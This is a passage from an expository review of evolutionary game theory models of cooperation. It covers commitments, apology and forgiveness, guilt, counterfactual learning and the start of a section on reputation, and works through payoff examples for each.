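Individuals may also use an institution that arranges the agreement, monitors compliance and collects a fee from those who sign up. Members then don't have to settle who bears the cost of proposing the agreement. Pereira and colleagues report that such an institution produces more cooperation and higher welfare than individuals who arrange their own agreements, although it has to require a higher level of participation to be worth setting up. They assume that the institution is honest and competent, but an official could also free-ride by keeping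 the fees and neglecting the monitoring.

### When free-riders on agreements are useful

Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017), in *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, found that proposers may depend on acceptors, which have been a problem in the models described so far. Proposers need the acceptors' help to establish themselves unless they know beforehand who intends to accept.

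The payoffs may explain this. In the table above, a proposer loses nothing when a partner refuses, but in an earlier version of the model that Pereira and colleagues describe, it still loses ε. A lone proposer among defectors therefore loses ε in every encounter. Among acceptors, it always finds a willing partner and earns b − c − ε, while the acceptors, who defect against each other, earn next to nothing. With b = 2, c = 1, ε = 0.4, β = 0.1 and 100 agents, its chance of taking over is about 0.8 per cent among defectors and 4 per cent among acceptors, compared with 1 per cent by pure chance. Since defectors and acceptors earn the same without proposers, a population can drift from defectors to acceptors, which gives proposers a better chance of taking over.

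In repeated games with errors, however, proposers and acceptors can't form this kind of alliance, and acceptors make it harder for proposers to emerge. If players can also apologise and lose too little payoff by doing so, acceptors take over and cooperation falls.

### More cooperation with less to show for it

Nearly all of these studies measure success by the level of cooperation. This measure is incomplete because agreements, monitoring and punishment have their own costs, which reduce the population's payoff in addition to the cost of cooperating, c.

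When a proposer meets a cheat, compensation transfers payoff from the cheat to the proposer, so their combined payoff is b − c − ε whatever the value of δ. Punishment reduces both agents' payoffs, so a population that is still punishing defectors can be worse off than one that leaves them unpunished. But once everyone cooperates, punishers have nobody to punish and each earns the full b − c, while proposers still give up some payoff to arrange agreements with partners who would have cooperated anyway.

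The cost-sharing proposers are the clearest example. They can be risk-dominant against free-riders up to ε = 2(b − c), where arranging the agreement uses up the entire gain from cooperating. With b = 2, c = 1 and ε = 1.8, a population of them would cooperate in every encounter, but each agent would earn 0.1, compared with 1 in a population of unconditional cooperators.

Han and colleagues examined the general problem in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024). They derived formulas for a population's long-run welfare, including the costs of incentives, under rewards and punishments from other agents or from an institution. Some of the incentives that produced a high level of cooperation left the population with lower welfare. They conclude that optimising welfare may be more important than maximising cooperation, and suggest that researchers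 consider welfare for other mechanisms too.

Two later papers start from that recommendation. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) considers an institution that can reward cooperators across the whole population or only in particular neighbourhoods. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) examines whether the cheapest way to reach a given level of cooperation is also the best for welfare, or whether maximising welfare requires spending a different amount.

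## Apology, forgiveness, revenge and guilt

In a long relationship, one partner will eventually break an agreement by accident. The other sees only a defection and has to decide whether to retaliate, end the relationship or carry on. The agent at fault can offer something to make up for the harm. Pereira, Han and their colleagues have modelled this offer as a payment to the injured partner, and later as a penalty the offender imposes on itself.

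### What one mistake does

When one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they retaliate in turn, which halves their earnings. Each alternates between receiving b and losing c, averaging (b − c)/2 per round until another mistake either restores cooperation or leaves both defecting. Grim trigger, a stricter strategy, cooperates until its partner defects once and then defects for the rest of the game, so one mistake permanently ends cooperation between two players who use it.

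Even rare accidents can affect many pairs of players. If each player errs in 1 per cent of rounds, about a third of pairs will have at least one accidental defection within twenty rounds. At an error rate of 5 per cent, nearly two thirds will have one within ten.

*Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) points out that strategies like tit-for-tat already contain a crude apology: the offender cooperates while the victim retaliates, in effect letting the victim hit back once. This often fails to end the conflict, so the paper proposes that the offender instead compensate the victim before the next round, and that the victim then continue to cooperate.

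### An apology as a payment

The apologising strategy in the 2013 model first proposes an agreement to cooperate for the whole repeated game, at an arrangement cost ε. Whenever one partner defects while the other cooperates, the defector owes a payment A. If it doesn't pay, the relationship ends and it owes a larger compensation δ for breaking the agreement.

Agents can cheat under this arrangement in two ways. *Silent cheats* accept the agreement, defect and never apologise, though they accept apologies from others. *Apologetic cheats* defect in every round and pay for an apology each time, which benefits them only if the gain from defecting exceeds the payment.

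The apologetic cheat shows how large an apology has to be. It earns b − A from each round with a cooperating partner, and it would earn b − c by cooperating. If A is smaller than c, apologising is simply a cheaper way of taking part than cooperating. The exact condition for apologisers to be risk-dominant against apologetic cheats is

A > c + 3ε(1 − ω) / (4(1 − 2α))

where ω is the probability of another round and α is the error rate. With c = 1, ε = 1, ω = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the apology has to exceed 1.08. The correction for ε is small because the partners arrange the agreement once and then use it for ten rounds on average. When Han and colleagues call an apology "sincere", they mean that it is costly enough, which need not involve any regret.

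Running the same model without the agreement, so that a partner who failed to apologise owed nothing, shows what the agreement contributes. The benefit b and the apology were both 2, and the compensation, where there was an agreement, was 2.5. A population of 100 spent the following shares of its time in each state.

| Strategy | With agreements | Without agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Apologisers | 75% | 23% |
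| Silent cheats | 6% | 48% |
| Apologetic cheats | 5% | 8% |
| Unconditional defectors | 10% | 18% |
| Unconditional cooperators | 4% | 0% |
| Cooperators who never apologise for mistakes | not included | 2% |

Apologisers with agreements also remained the most common strategy when the researchers added tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift, at error rates up to 20 per cent. When the researchers then removed the apologisers, defectors took over.

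Apology does poorly without agreements, but this result depends heavily on what happens after an unpaid defection. Under the paper's payoff formulas, a silent cheat earns about 1.05 per round from an apologiser, slightly more than the 0.95 that two apologisers earn from each other. If the relationship instead ended at the first unpaid defection, as in the paper's verbal description, the cheat would gain 2 once, which is only 0.2 per round over ten rounds. Apologisers would then be risk-dominant against silent cheats even without an agreement. The finding that apology needs an agreement therefore holds when victims give a silent cheat further chances, but may not hold when they leave.

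Han and colleagues also varied the size of the apology. Without agreements, apologisers were most common at a moderate payment and became rarer above it. With agreements, the best payment was much higher and rose with the benefit of cooperation. Large apologies probably burden honest agents when there are no agreements, because an honest agent that defects by accident pays a silent cheat, which never pays anything back. Compensation for breaking an agreement removes this imbalance, so the apology can be large enough to deter apologetic cheats.

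The researchers fixed the apology payment in each run of this model and compared the runs, so it is a little misleading to say that larger payments "evolve" in it. In later work, the agents' strategies could include the size of the payment. Pereira and colleagues report that in both cases the payment had to be large enough for apology to work.

### When forgiveness beats revenge

In 2015, Martinez-Vaquero, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts extended the model to agents that could either take revenge for a broken agreement or forgive it. Agents that took revenge collected what the offender owed and defected from then on, while agents that forgave kept the agreement going.

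According to Pereira and colleagues, when agents could not apologize, the most successful ones were usually vengeful. These agents proposed agreements and kept them except by accident, but defected in the remaining rounds once a partner had broken one. They could do better than tit-for-tat. Forgiving agents did better than vengeful ones only when arranging an agreement reduced payoffs enough relative to the benefit of cooperation.

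The reason is probably that agents need time to recover the arrangement cost. Suppose again that each player errs in 5 per cent of rounds and that the game lasts ten rounds on average. Two vengeful agents can expect about five rounds of mutual cooperation before a mistake or the end of the game stops them, while two forgiving agents can expect about nine. If the arrangement cost is low, five rounds are more than enough to recover it, and revenge gives better protection against cheats. Five rounds may be too few to recover a high cost.

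Apologies improve the prospects of forgiveness, but only above a minimum size, called the sincerity threshold. Below it, cooperation is lower than revenge alone would produce, and agents that accept agreements, defect and then offer excuses come to dominate the population.

If we ignore the cost of the agreement, a donation game with b = 2, c = 1 and exactly ten rounds shows why a low-cost apology can be worse than none.

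| | Apologetic cheat's total | Partner's total |
|---|---|---|
| Partner forgives for an apology of 0.5 | 15 | −5 |
| Partner forgives for an apology of 1.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Partner takes revenge after the first defection | 2 at most | −1 or more |

An honest cooperator would earn 10 from the same partner. A cheat that gives up 0.5 to be forgiven does better than that, and much better than it would against a vengeful partner. If it must give up 1.5, it does worse than an honest agent, and its partner ends up with a gain. Forgiveness removes the threat of revenge that kept cheats out, so the apology must be large enough to deter them.

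Pereira and colleagues note that an apology can also be so costly that it prevents the offender from cooperating in future. If another round always follows with probability 0.9, the offender can expect nine more rounds, each with a payoff of b − c = 1. Ignoring further mistakes and any penalty for leaving, it should apologise if the cost is below about 9 and leave if it is higher. Here forgiveness works for a wide range of apology costs, from roughly 1 to 9. The range narrows as relationships get shorter, and it disappears when the offender expects only one more round.

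These results held even when mistakes were frequent. Forgiving agents never learn whether a defection was accidental or deliberate. They impose a penalty for both that occasional offenders can bear but habitual offenders can't.

### Guilt as a cost to oneself

An apology in these models benefits the victim. In *Evolutionary Game Theory Modelling of Guilt* (2017), Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues removed that benefit and asked whether a purely internal penalty could spread. They published a longer paper, *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, the same year.

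Each agent's strategy includes a guilt threshold G. The agent also has a count g, which starts at zero and rises by one whenever it does something it regards as wrong. Once g reaches G, the agent can relieve its guilt by apologising or, if it can't apologise, by punishing itself. Either way it loses γ, and g falls by one. (This γ is unrelated to the γ(j) in the fixation formula.) The apology here is only an honest sign of guilt, so the partner gains nothing from it.

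Most of the analysis uses two extreme types of agent: those with a guilt threshold of G = 0, which feel guilty after every defection, and those with an infinite threshold, which never feel guilty and so never incur the penalty for guilt. Agents with thresholds in between can defect several times before their guilt takes effect. The results reportedly also hold for these agents, as long as the threshold is lower than the number of rounds.

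Guilt may or may not change what the agent does next, and this is a separate part of its strategy. Besides unconditional cooperators, which have nothing to feel guilty about, three strategies matter:

- A *guiltless defector* always defects and never pays γ.
- An *unrepentant defector* feels guilty and pays γ but goes on defecting.
- A *reformer* defects in the first round, feels guilty, pays γ and cooperates from then on.

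Every defection in this model is deliberate, including the reformer's first. Guilt therefore has to turn a defector into a cooperator, whereas apology only had to keep two cooperators together after an accidental defection.

### Guilt that ignores the partner

In the first version of the model, an agent that defects feels guilty whatever its partner does. One of the paper's examples is a donation game with b = 4 and c = 1, in which an agent gets 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and γ = 1.

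When a reformer plays a guiltless defector, both defect in the first round and earn 0. The reformer then loses 1 to guilt and cooperates for nine rounds, losing 1 in each, for a total of −10. The guiltless defector earns 4 in each of those nine rounds, for a total of 36. When two reformers play each other, they also earn 0 in the first round and lose 1 each to guilt, but they then cooperate for nine rounds and each earn 3 per round, so both finish with 26.

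Reformers do very well together, scoring 26 each, but a guiltless defector among them scores 36. A reformer among guiltless defectors scores −10, while they score 0 with each other. Guiltless defection is therefore the better strategy in both cases, and in the simulations it dominated the population at every guilt cost the researchers tried.

The guilt cost accounts for only 1 of the 10 points that the reformer loses against the guiltless defector. The reformer loses the other 9 by cooperating with a partner that has shown no sign that it will stop defecting. Lowering γ to zero would leave the reformer with −9 and the defector with the same 36. This kind of guilt is exploitable because the agent reforms unilaterally.

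### Social guilt

In the second version, an agent that defects feels guilty only if its partner cooperated or showed guilt after defecting. A reformer with social guilt therefore incurs no guilt penalty against a guiltless defector and has no reason to change, so it keeps defecting and both earn 0 in all ten rounds. Two reformers see each other's guilt after the first round, so they still reform and earn 26 each.

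| Ten-round total (γ = 1) | Guilt ignores the partner | Social guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Reformer against guiltless defector | −10 | 0 |
| Guiltless defector against reformer | 36 | 0 |
| Reformer against reformer | 26 | 26 |
| Guiltless defector against guiltless defector | 0 | 0 |

A guiltless defector now gains nothing from reformers. A lone reformer among guiltless defectors earns 0, like everyone else, and two reformers are enough to have an advantage. Tit-for-tat has a harder start, because a lone tit-for-tat player loses its first round to every defector.

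Pereira and colleagues connect social guilt with intention recognition, because the agent has to know whether its partner feels guilty. They suggest it could use signs such as a frown or an averted gaze. They also argue that the rule fits common sense, since guilt about harming somebody seems out of place if that person means to harm you too. This argument is open to doubt, because many moral traditions hold that wronging a wrongdoer is still wrong, and an agent with social guilt can defect against guiltless partners forever without feeling guilty.

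The guilt cost matters more in this version, because it has to separate reformers from unrepentant defectors. An unrepentant defector shows guilt, so a reformer responds by cooperating, and the unrepentant defector then exploits it at a price of γ per round. With γ = 1, it earns 36 − 10 = 26 from a reformer, exactly what a reformer would earn. With γ = 2 it earns 16, while two reformers earn 25 each. The general condition for reformers to be risk-dominant against both kinds of defector is

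(T + P − R − S)/2 < γ < (Ω − 1)(R − P)

where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector, and Ω is the number of rounds. In the example this means that γ must lie between 1 and 27. In any donation game the lower limit is simply c, the cost of cooperating. That is nearly the same limit as for apologies, and for the same reason: an agent must not be able to defect, settle its account and come out ahead.

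The upper limit of 27 is a poor guide to choosing γ. Above γ = 1, unconditional cooperators do slightly better than reformers because they never defect and so never incur the guilt cost. With γ = 2, cooperators earn 30 from each other, while a reformer earns 29 from a cooperator. Cooperators can therefore displace reformers, and guiltless defectors can then exploit the cooperators, gaining 4 per round. The larger γ is, the sooner this happens. A guilt cost a little above c is enough to deter defection without penalising the reformer's first round too heavily.

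### Guilt among neighbours

The 2017 models left out the effort of paying attention to a partner's feelings. In *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023) represented this effort as a social cost, γs, for agents whose guilt depends on the partner. They put both forms of guilt into the same population, so that agents with non-social guilt could benefit from avoiding γs.

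In a well-mixed population, social guilt loses its advantage because reformers with non-social guilt behave the same way toward other reformers but avoid the payoff loss γs. They displace reformers with social guilt, but guiltless defectors then exploit them and take over, so non-social guilt never establishes itself. If γs is small enough, reformers with social guilt can invade the defectors and the cycle begins again.

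Reformers with social guilt are risk-dominant against guiltless defectors in a ten-round donation game if

γ + 11γs < 9(b − c)

The social cost (γs) counts eleven times and the guilt cost (γ) only once, because a reformer must check a guiltless partner in every round. With c = 1 and γ = 1, the social cost must stay below about 2.4 when b = 4 and below about 0.7 when b = 2. Cimpeanu and colleagues found that cooperation in the well-mixed population peaked when γ was about equal to c, provided γs was small.

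The agents then played on networks, where each agent played with and copied only its direct neighbours. One network was a square grid of 900 agents with four neighbours each. The others were scale-free networks of 1,000 agents, in which most agents have few links and a few hubs have very many. On both types of network, guilt-prone strategies spread over a much wider range of costs than in the well-mixed population. On the grid with b = 2 and a social cost of at most 0.1, reformers with social guilt dominated for guilt costs between about 1 and 8. Non-social guilt now survived at some settings on the grid, and with b = 4 it became common on the scale-free networks.

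The payoffs from the ten-round example show how clustering protects non-social guilt. Suppose a straight border on the grid separates reformers from guiltless defectors. A reformer at the border has three reformers and one defector as neighbours, so it earns 3 × 26 − 10 = 68. A defector at the border earns 36 from its one reformer neighbour and nothing from its three defector neighbours. Defectors at the border therefore tend to copy the reformers next to them.

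But a single defector surrounded by reformers earns 4 × 36 = 144, while each of its neighbours earns 68. Defection will therefore spread at first, until most of the defectors' neighbours are also defectors. Clusters can thus limit the spread of defectors without eliminating them, which is consistent with the mixed populations that Cimpeanu and colleagues observed.

Guilt doesn't explain all of the extra cooperation, because clustering also protects unconditional cooperators. On the grid with b = 4, they were the most common strategy over a wide range of costs. Social guilt protects cooperative agents from defectors in a well-mixed population, but the network structure provided much of that protection by making the two unlikely to meet, so agents with mostly similar neighbours had less need to check whether those neighbours felt guilty.

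### Guilt that can be faked

All these guilt models assume that signs of guilt are honest. An agent that looked guilty after each defection but never incurred the penalty γ would be worse for reformers than an unrepentant defector. In the ten-round example, it would earn 36 from a reformer with social guilt, as much as a guiltless defector earns from a reformer whose guilt does not depend on the partner.

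Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), two philosophers working independently of Pereira's group, put this problem at the centre of their model in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*. Agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and sometimes make mistakes. Guilt-prone agents play the grim trigger, but they give up some payoff to apologise after defecting by accident, and they return to cooperation when a partner apologises to them. *Fakers* always defect and always apologise, but their partner believes each apology only with probability p. Once a guilt-prone agent disbelieves an apology, it defects for the rest of the game.

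An apology can keep fakers out even when it costs less than a single defection gains. Suppose the game lasts twenty rounds on average and fakers are believable 95 per cent of the time. Ignoring accidents and the cost of apologising, a faker can expect to exploit a guilt-prone partner for about ten rounds and earn around 40.5 points in total, compared with 40 each for two guilt-prone agents playing together. If each apology costs 0.4 points, the faker loses about 4 points over those ten rounds, while a guilt-prone agent loses points only when it apologises for its rare mistakes.

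Rosenstock and O'Connor measured how many starting mixtures of strategies led to a population of guilt-prone agents under the replicator equation. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the cost that most favoured guilt, among those they tried, was 0.4 when p = 0.95 and 0.2 when p = 0.9. When guilt was harder to fake than at p = 0.9, any cost made it less likely to evolve, because the cost hurt guilt-prone agents more than it deterred fakers. Guilt was also more likely to evolve in longer relationships, and when convincing a partner was more costly for fakers than for honest agents.

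These results limit the rule that the cost of a defection must exceed c to cases where the agent bears that cost and its partner always forgives. If partners can sometimes tell a false apology from a true one and leave for good, the risk of losing a partner also deters defection, so the cost can be lower. However, the 75 per cent for apologisers may overstate how secure guilt is in this model. Unconditional defection is always evolutionarily stable, and so is the ordinary grim trigger whenever apologies have a cost. Whether guilt evolves therefore depends on the initial mix of strategies in the population.

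Michael Deem and Grant Ramsey, also philosophers, use argument to study the evolution of guilt. Rosenstock and O'Connor report that Deem and Ramsey find guilt puzzling because guilty people act in ways that seem to go against their own interests, such as behaving well when nobody would catch them misbehaving, accepting punishment and even punishing themselves. In both sets of models, guilt spreads only when it benefits the individuals who have it. The models therefore offer an alternative to explaining this behavior by supposing that guilt evolved for the good of the group.

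Deem and Ramsey also observe that guilt, unlike some other emotions, has no standard facial expression or posture. This is a difficulty for the social guilt model, which requires agents to recognise guilt in others reliably. It is less of a difficulty for Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, which allows for agents who fake guilt. In a 2022 paper that Cimpeanu and colleagues cite, Ramsey and Deem argue that the emergence of guilt depended on empathy. The social guilt model assumes that agents can read a partner's feelings, so an account of how empathy evolved would fill a gap in it. Rosenstock and O'Connor's model has a similar gap. Its guilt-prone agents both apologise and forgive, but Rosenstock and O'Connor acknowledge that the model doesn't explain how the two habits came to go together.

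### Is the cost an emotion?

The results would be identical if γ stood for a fine or wasted time instead of guilt, because nothing in the payoffs is specific to guilt.

Pereira and colleagues give a functionalist answer, treating emotions as strategies in an abstract game, "sans specific embodiment nor subjective quale" (a quale is the felt quality of an experience). On this view, guilt is defined by its role. γ fits that role in some ways, since it lowers the wrongdoer's payoff after a wrong, accompanies a visible sign of remorse and goes together with better behaviour. There is some evidence for this pattern in people. Cimpeanu and colleagues cite an experiment, published by Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au in 2003, in which inducing guilt made previously uncooperative players more cooperative.

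Rosenstock and O'Connor make a more modest claim. They model guilt-proneness as a behavioural strategy, not an emotion. Psychologists have found that guilt leads people to apologise and make amends, so if a model shows that such behaviour is beneficial under certain conditions, guilt would have been useful then. Other traits could have produced the same behaviour, but since people do have guilt, Rosenstock and O'Connor think it reasonable to ask what made it useful.

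The functionalist answer is the more ambitious of the two, but the model only partly supports it. The model leaves out a central part of guilt's role, which is that the prospect of feeling guilty stops people from doing wrong. Pereira and colleagues stress this effect and suggest that people would break far more rules without it. Yet the reformer in their model begins every game by defecting and doesn't anticipate its guilt, however large γ is.

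The cost also doesn't influence what the agent does afterwards. A reformer reforms because its strategy specifies it, while an unrepentant defector incurs the same γ and keeps defecting. If we doubled γ in the middle of a game, both would behave as before. The cost affects only their payoffs, and through those the chance that others will copy them. A person acts to avoid or relieve guilt because it is unpleasant, whereas in these populations guilt affects behaviour through social learning, which removes strategies that incur too much of it.

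An earlier model by Benoit Gaudou, Emiliano Lorini and Eunate Mayor (2014) includes aversion to guilt in the quantity that an agent tries to maximise, so a more guilt-averse agent can choose differently in the same situation. Pereira and colleagues fairly contrast this with their own approach, which relies on social learning. But because the aversion helps to determine what the agent does, a functionalist has a better case for calling the modelled quantity guilt in the 2014 model than in theirs.

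## Counterfactual thinking as an alternative to imitation

In the models described so far, agents change their strategies only by random mutation or imitation, and imitators can copy only strategies already in use. Imitation is also a doubtful description of human behaviour, since experiments often contradict the assumption that people copy their more successful neighbours (*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, 2026).

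People can also learn by asking what would have happened if they had acted differently, which psychologists call counterfactual thinking. In *Counterfactual Thinking in Cooperation Dynamics*, Pereira and Santos gave a simple form of this ability to agents in a population. After a game, these agents work out what the other action would have earned them if everyone else in the group had acted the same way.

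### The update rule

A counterfactual thinker switches to the other action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(payoff the other action would have earned − own payoff)))

This is the same function as in the imitation rule, but with a different comparison inside it.

| | Imitation | Counterfactual thinking |
|---|---|---|
| The agent compares its payoff with | what another agent earned | what it would have earned itself |
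| It needs to know | the other agent's strategy and payoff | the rules of the game and what its partners did |
| β reflects | how accurately it compares payoffs | how accurately it estimates the imagined payoff |
| If everyone acts alike | nothing changes without mutation | it can still switch |

Another agent's payoff can be a poor guide to what an agent would earn by copying it. In a public goods game with five players, a contribution of 1 and a multiplier of 3, a contributor sees that a free-rider in the same group earned 1 more. But if the contributor had kept its 1, its share of the pot would have fallen by 0.6, so it would have gained only 0.4. *The Cooperation Ceiling* discusses a closely related rule, introspection dynamics, and considers it well suited to populations whose members differ, because each player asks whether an action would work for itself.

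Counterfactual thinkers also revise their behaviour more often. In a population of 50 with one cooperator, the chance per step that a defector is selected for revision and meets the cooperator, as imitation requires, is 2 per cent. Counterfactual thinking requires no such meeting, so a defector has a 98 per cent chance of being selected and able to revise. Fernandes, Santos and Paiva, in *Counterfactual Thinking in Stochastic Dynamics of Cooperation*, cite this difference as the reason counterfactual thinking has a stronger effect than imitation at the same β.

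### Reaching a threshold

Pereira and Santos used a group version of the stag hunt, which works like the public goods game except that the pot pays out only if at least M players contribute. (Here M is the minimum number of contributors, not the group size as in the earlier public goods game.) With k contributors in a group of n players, a free-rider earns krc/n if k is at least M and nothing otherwise. A contributor earns c less than a free-rider in the same group, so it loses c if fewer than M players contribute.

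Suppose there are six players, three of whom must contribute, with c = 1 and r = 5. The table shows what each type of player earns and what it would have earned from the other action.

| Contributors | Contributor earns | Had it not contributed | Free-rider earns | Had it contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.33 |
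| 4 | 2.33 | 2.5 | 3.33 | 3.17 |
| 5 | 3.17 | 3.33 | 4.17 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.17 | – | – |

With two contributors, each of the four free-riders calculates that it would have earned 1.5 by joining. Once one joins, the group has three contributors and nobody can gain by switching. If a fourth joins anyway, each contributor calculates that it would have earned 2.5 by leaving, instead of 2.33. Counterfactual thinking therefore leads the group to settle at three contributors, although everyone would earn 4 if all six contributed.

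The group doesn't always get that far. A single contributor would have done better by leaving, and nobody else gains by joining, so the group goes back to zero contributors. With two contributors, the number can rise or fall, since each of them would have gained 1 by leaving. The reasoning also assumes that the others will repeat their last action. If all four free-riders joined at once, the group would have six contributors, all with a reason to leave.

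*Generalized Social Dilemmas* classifies this game as a "relaxed" social dilemma, because a player can gain by cooperating when the group is exactly one contributor short. A player can never gain by cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. In the donation game, which is one form of it, defecting always earns c more, so counterfactual thinking always favours defection. With β = 0.1 and c = 1, a population of counterfactual thinkers would still cooperate about 47 per cent of the time, far above the 0.004 per cent baseline for imitators, but only because they often act against their own reasoning at such a low β. At β = 5 the figure falls to 0.7 per cent.

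The same kind of reasoning can help in a dilemma with more than two actions. *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* (2022) applies introspection to a game in which two travellers each claim compensation for lost luggage. Both receive the lower claim, but whoever made it gets a small bonus and the other pays a small penalty. Each traveller gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the standard prediction is that both make the lowest possible claim. But players who consider alternatives at random often reach high claims. With a bonus of 2, a traveller who claimed 10 against a partner's 50 earned 12 and would have earned 42 by claiming 40.

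### Adding counterfactual thinkers to a population of imitators

In a population, agents play in many randomly drawn groups and compare average payoffs. Pereira and Santos simulated 50 agents in groups of six, with M = 3, r = 5.5, c = 1, a mutation rate of 0.01 and β = 5. Most of the time, a population of imitators had few cooperators, while a population of counterfactual thinkers maintained cooperation.

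Cooperation can go beyond the threshold here because the number of contributors varies across random groups. Contributing is worthwhile on average if between 15 and 38 of the other 49 agents contribute. Even when most agents contribute, a few groups will be exactly one contributor short of the threshold, and the chance of being in one makes up for the small loss in the other groups.

In a mixed population, each revision uses counterfactual thinking with a fixed probability and imitation otherwise. Pereira and Santos found that a small share of counterfactual thinking was enough to make a population of imitators highly cooperative. The share needed depends on β. The formulas in Fernandes and colleagues' paper give the following results for the six-player game with r = 5.5, keeping β = 5 for imitation.

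| How agents revise their strategies | Time with more than a third of agents cooperating |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | under 0.001% |
| 10% counterfactual, β = 5 | 0.03% |
| 30% counterfactual, β = 5 | about 46% |
| 10% counterfactual, β = 1 | about 48% |
| Imitation only, mutation rate of 0.037 | about 10% |

Less accurate counterfactual thinkers are more useful in this game. When everyone else defects, a contributor loses 1. At β = 5, a counterfactual thinker contributes anyway with probability 0.007, but at β = 1 the probability is 0.27. These mistakes supply the first contributors, which the population needs before reasoning about the threshold can help. The last row of the table shows the effect of mistakes alone. There, mutation produces a first cooperator as often as the less accurate counterfactual thinkers do, but the population is cooperative only about a tenth of the time. The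 rest of the effect comes from counterfactual thinkers' tendency to contribute when enough others do.

This matters for Fernandes and colleagues' results because they used β = 1 for counterfactual thinking and β = 5 for imitation. They examined groups of ten in a population of 50, with M = 6, r = 8.5 and a mutation rate of 0.02. As the share of counterfactual thinking increased, cooperation and the share of groups that met the threshold both rose steeply, peaked and then declined.

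They also varied r, with M = 5, and found that the steep early rise occurred only when r was close to the group size. When r was below M, cooperators could not survive among imitators, and more counterfactual thinking always helped. When r was greater than the group size, more counterfactual thinking nearly always did harm, because players in a successful group gain more by contributing than they give up, so imitators already do well. With r = 12, for example, a player gains 0.2 by contributing, but a counterfactual thinker with β = 1 would still stop contributing 45 per cent of the time. Imitators surrounded by contributors do not make this mistake because they have nobody to copy it from.

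The effect of accuracy varies between games. *Evolutionary hypergame dynamics* (2025) combines introspection with social learning in a game whose three strategies beat one another in a cycle. It finds that more rational players make cooperation easier.

### Who does the cooperating

In the mixed population above, any agent may imitate at one step and use counterfactual thinking at the next. Fernandes and colleagues also studied populations in which each agent always used the same rule, to measure how much each type cooperated. Imitators became highly cooperative, but counterfactual thinkers did not.

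Fernandes (2021), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Cooperation under Different Learning Rules*, found a similar pattern in a game where a group that falls short of its threshold risks losing everything. At a 20 per cent risk, cooperation among 100 agents was highest when 90 were imitators and 10 were counterfactual thinkers. The counterfactual thinkers themselves cooperated less in this mix than in any other.

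In one of the stag hunts that Fernandes and colleagues used, with groups of ten, c = 0.3 and r = 9.5, counterfactual thinkers have a low level of cooperation mostly because they are nearly indifferent between contributing and not contributing, rather than because they persuade others to cooperate and then exploit them. A contributor to a safely successful group would have gained only 0.015 by not contributing, so with β = 5 it stops contributing 52 per cent of the time.

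Even so, an agent that contributes less often to groups that succeed anyway has a higher payoff. If agents could copy one another's learning rules as well as their actions, counterfactual thinking might spread beyond the share that is best for cooperation. The researchers set this share themselves in all of these models, so none of them tests this possibility. *When groups attract* (2026) notes that most studies give individuals one learning rule for life, and instead lets agents' rules change along with cooperation. But these rules are forms of imitation based on individual or group success.

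### Regret or moral reasoning?

Pereira and colleagues connect counterfactual thinking with moral responsibility, which they describe as comparing the world after our actions with the world as it would have been without them. They cite research in which prisoners who thought about how their crimes and convictions could have gone differently blamed themselves more and felt guiltier. Pereira also uses counterfactuals in logic-programming models of moral judgement to examine whether an agent intended a harm.

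The update rule, however, depends only on the agent's own payoff, and Pereira and Santos call this version "egotistic". In the six-player example, a third contributor raises the group's total payoff from −2 to 12 but contributes only because its own payoff rises by 1.5. A fourth contributor who stops contributing gains 0.17 and reduces the others' combined payoff by 4.17. The rule treats both changes as improvements. This is close to regret about a missed gain, which can follow helping as easily as failing to help.

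People who have just played such a game may not reason this way by default. *New paper on counterfactual thoughts about cooperation in social dilemmas* summarises a study in which Stefania Pighin, Ruth Byrne and Katya Tentori asked players of the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the game of chicken how things could have turned out differently. Players tended to imagine the other player making a different decision, rather than themselves. The update rule, by contrast, holds the others' actions fixed and changes the agent's own. People may still be able to reason about their own alternatives when they need to choose their next move.

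Pereira and Santos mention, but did not model, a more considerate version in which an agent looks for an action that would have improved its own payoff without making its partner worse off. Their reason is still prudent, since the partner might otherwise react badly. If agents followed this version without error, the fourth contributor would keep contributing, because stopping would hurt the others. But a free-rider would still not become the fourth contributor, because it would lose 0.17 by doing so. In the donation game, cooperators and defectors would both keep their current strategies.

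Suppose agents instead compared the group's total payoff under each action. From three contributors upwards, each additional one raises the total by 4, so these agents would continue until all six contributed. In the donation game they would always cooperate, since helping adds b − c to the two players' combined payoff. Their counterfactual reasoning would be the same as before except for whose payoffs they care about, which the update rule takes as given.

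## Reputation and the norms by which agents are judged

An agent never gains by helping in a single donation game, but it may gain later if bystanders see what it does and treat it accordingly. The biologist Richard Alexander called this indirect reciprocity. For example, Alice helps Bob because Bob helped Carol, although Bob has never done anything for Alice. *The complexity of human cooperation under indirect reciprocity* (Santos, Pacheco and Santos, 2021) reviews thirty years of models of indirect reciprocity. In most of them, agents label each other good or bad, and a shared rule determines which label an agent gets after helping or refusing to help. This rule gives agents a norm for judging what others do, which the earlier models lacked.

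### How much agents need to know

Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, summarises indirect reciprocity in one inequality. Suppose a population contains defectors and *discriminators*, which refuse to help a partner with a bad reputation. A discriminator knows its partner's reputation with probability q and helps when it doesn't know. Among discriminators, each one receives b and gives up c, while a defector receives help only from those who don't know its reputation and earns (1 − q)b. The discriminators therefore keep defectors out if b − c > (1 − q)b, or

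q > c/b

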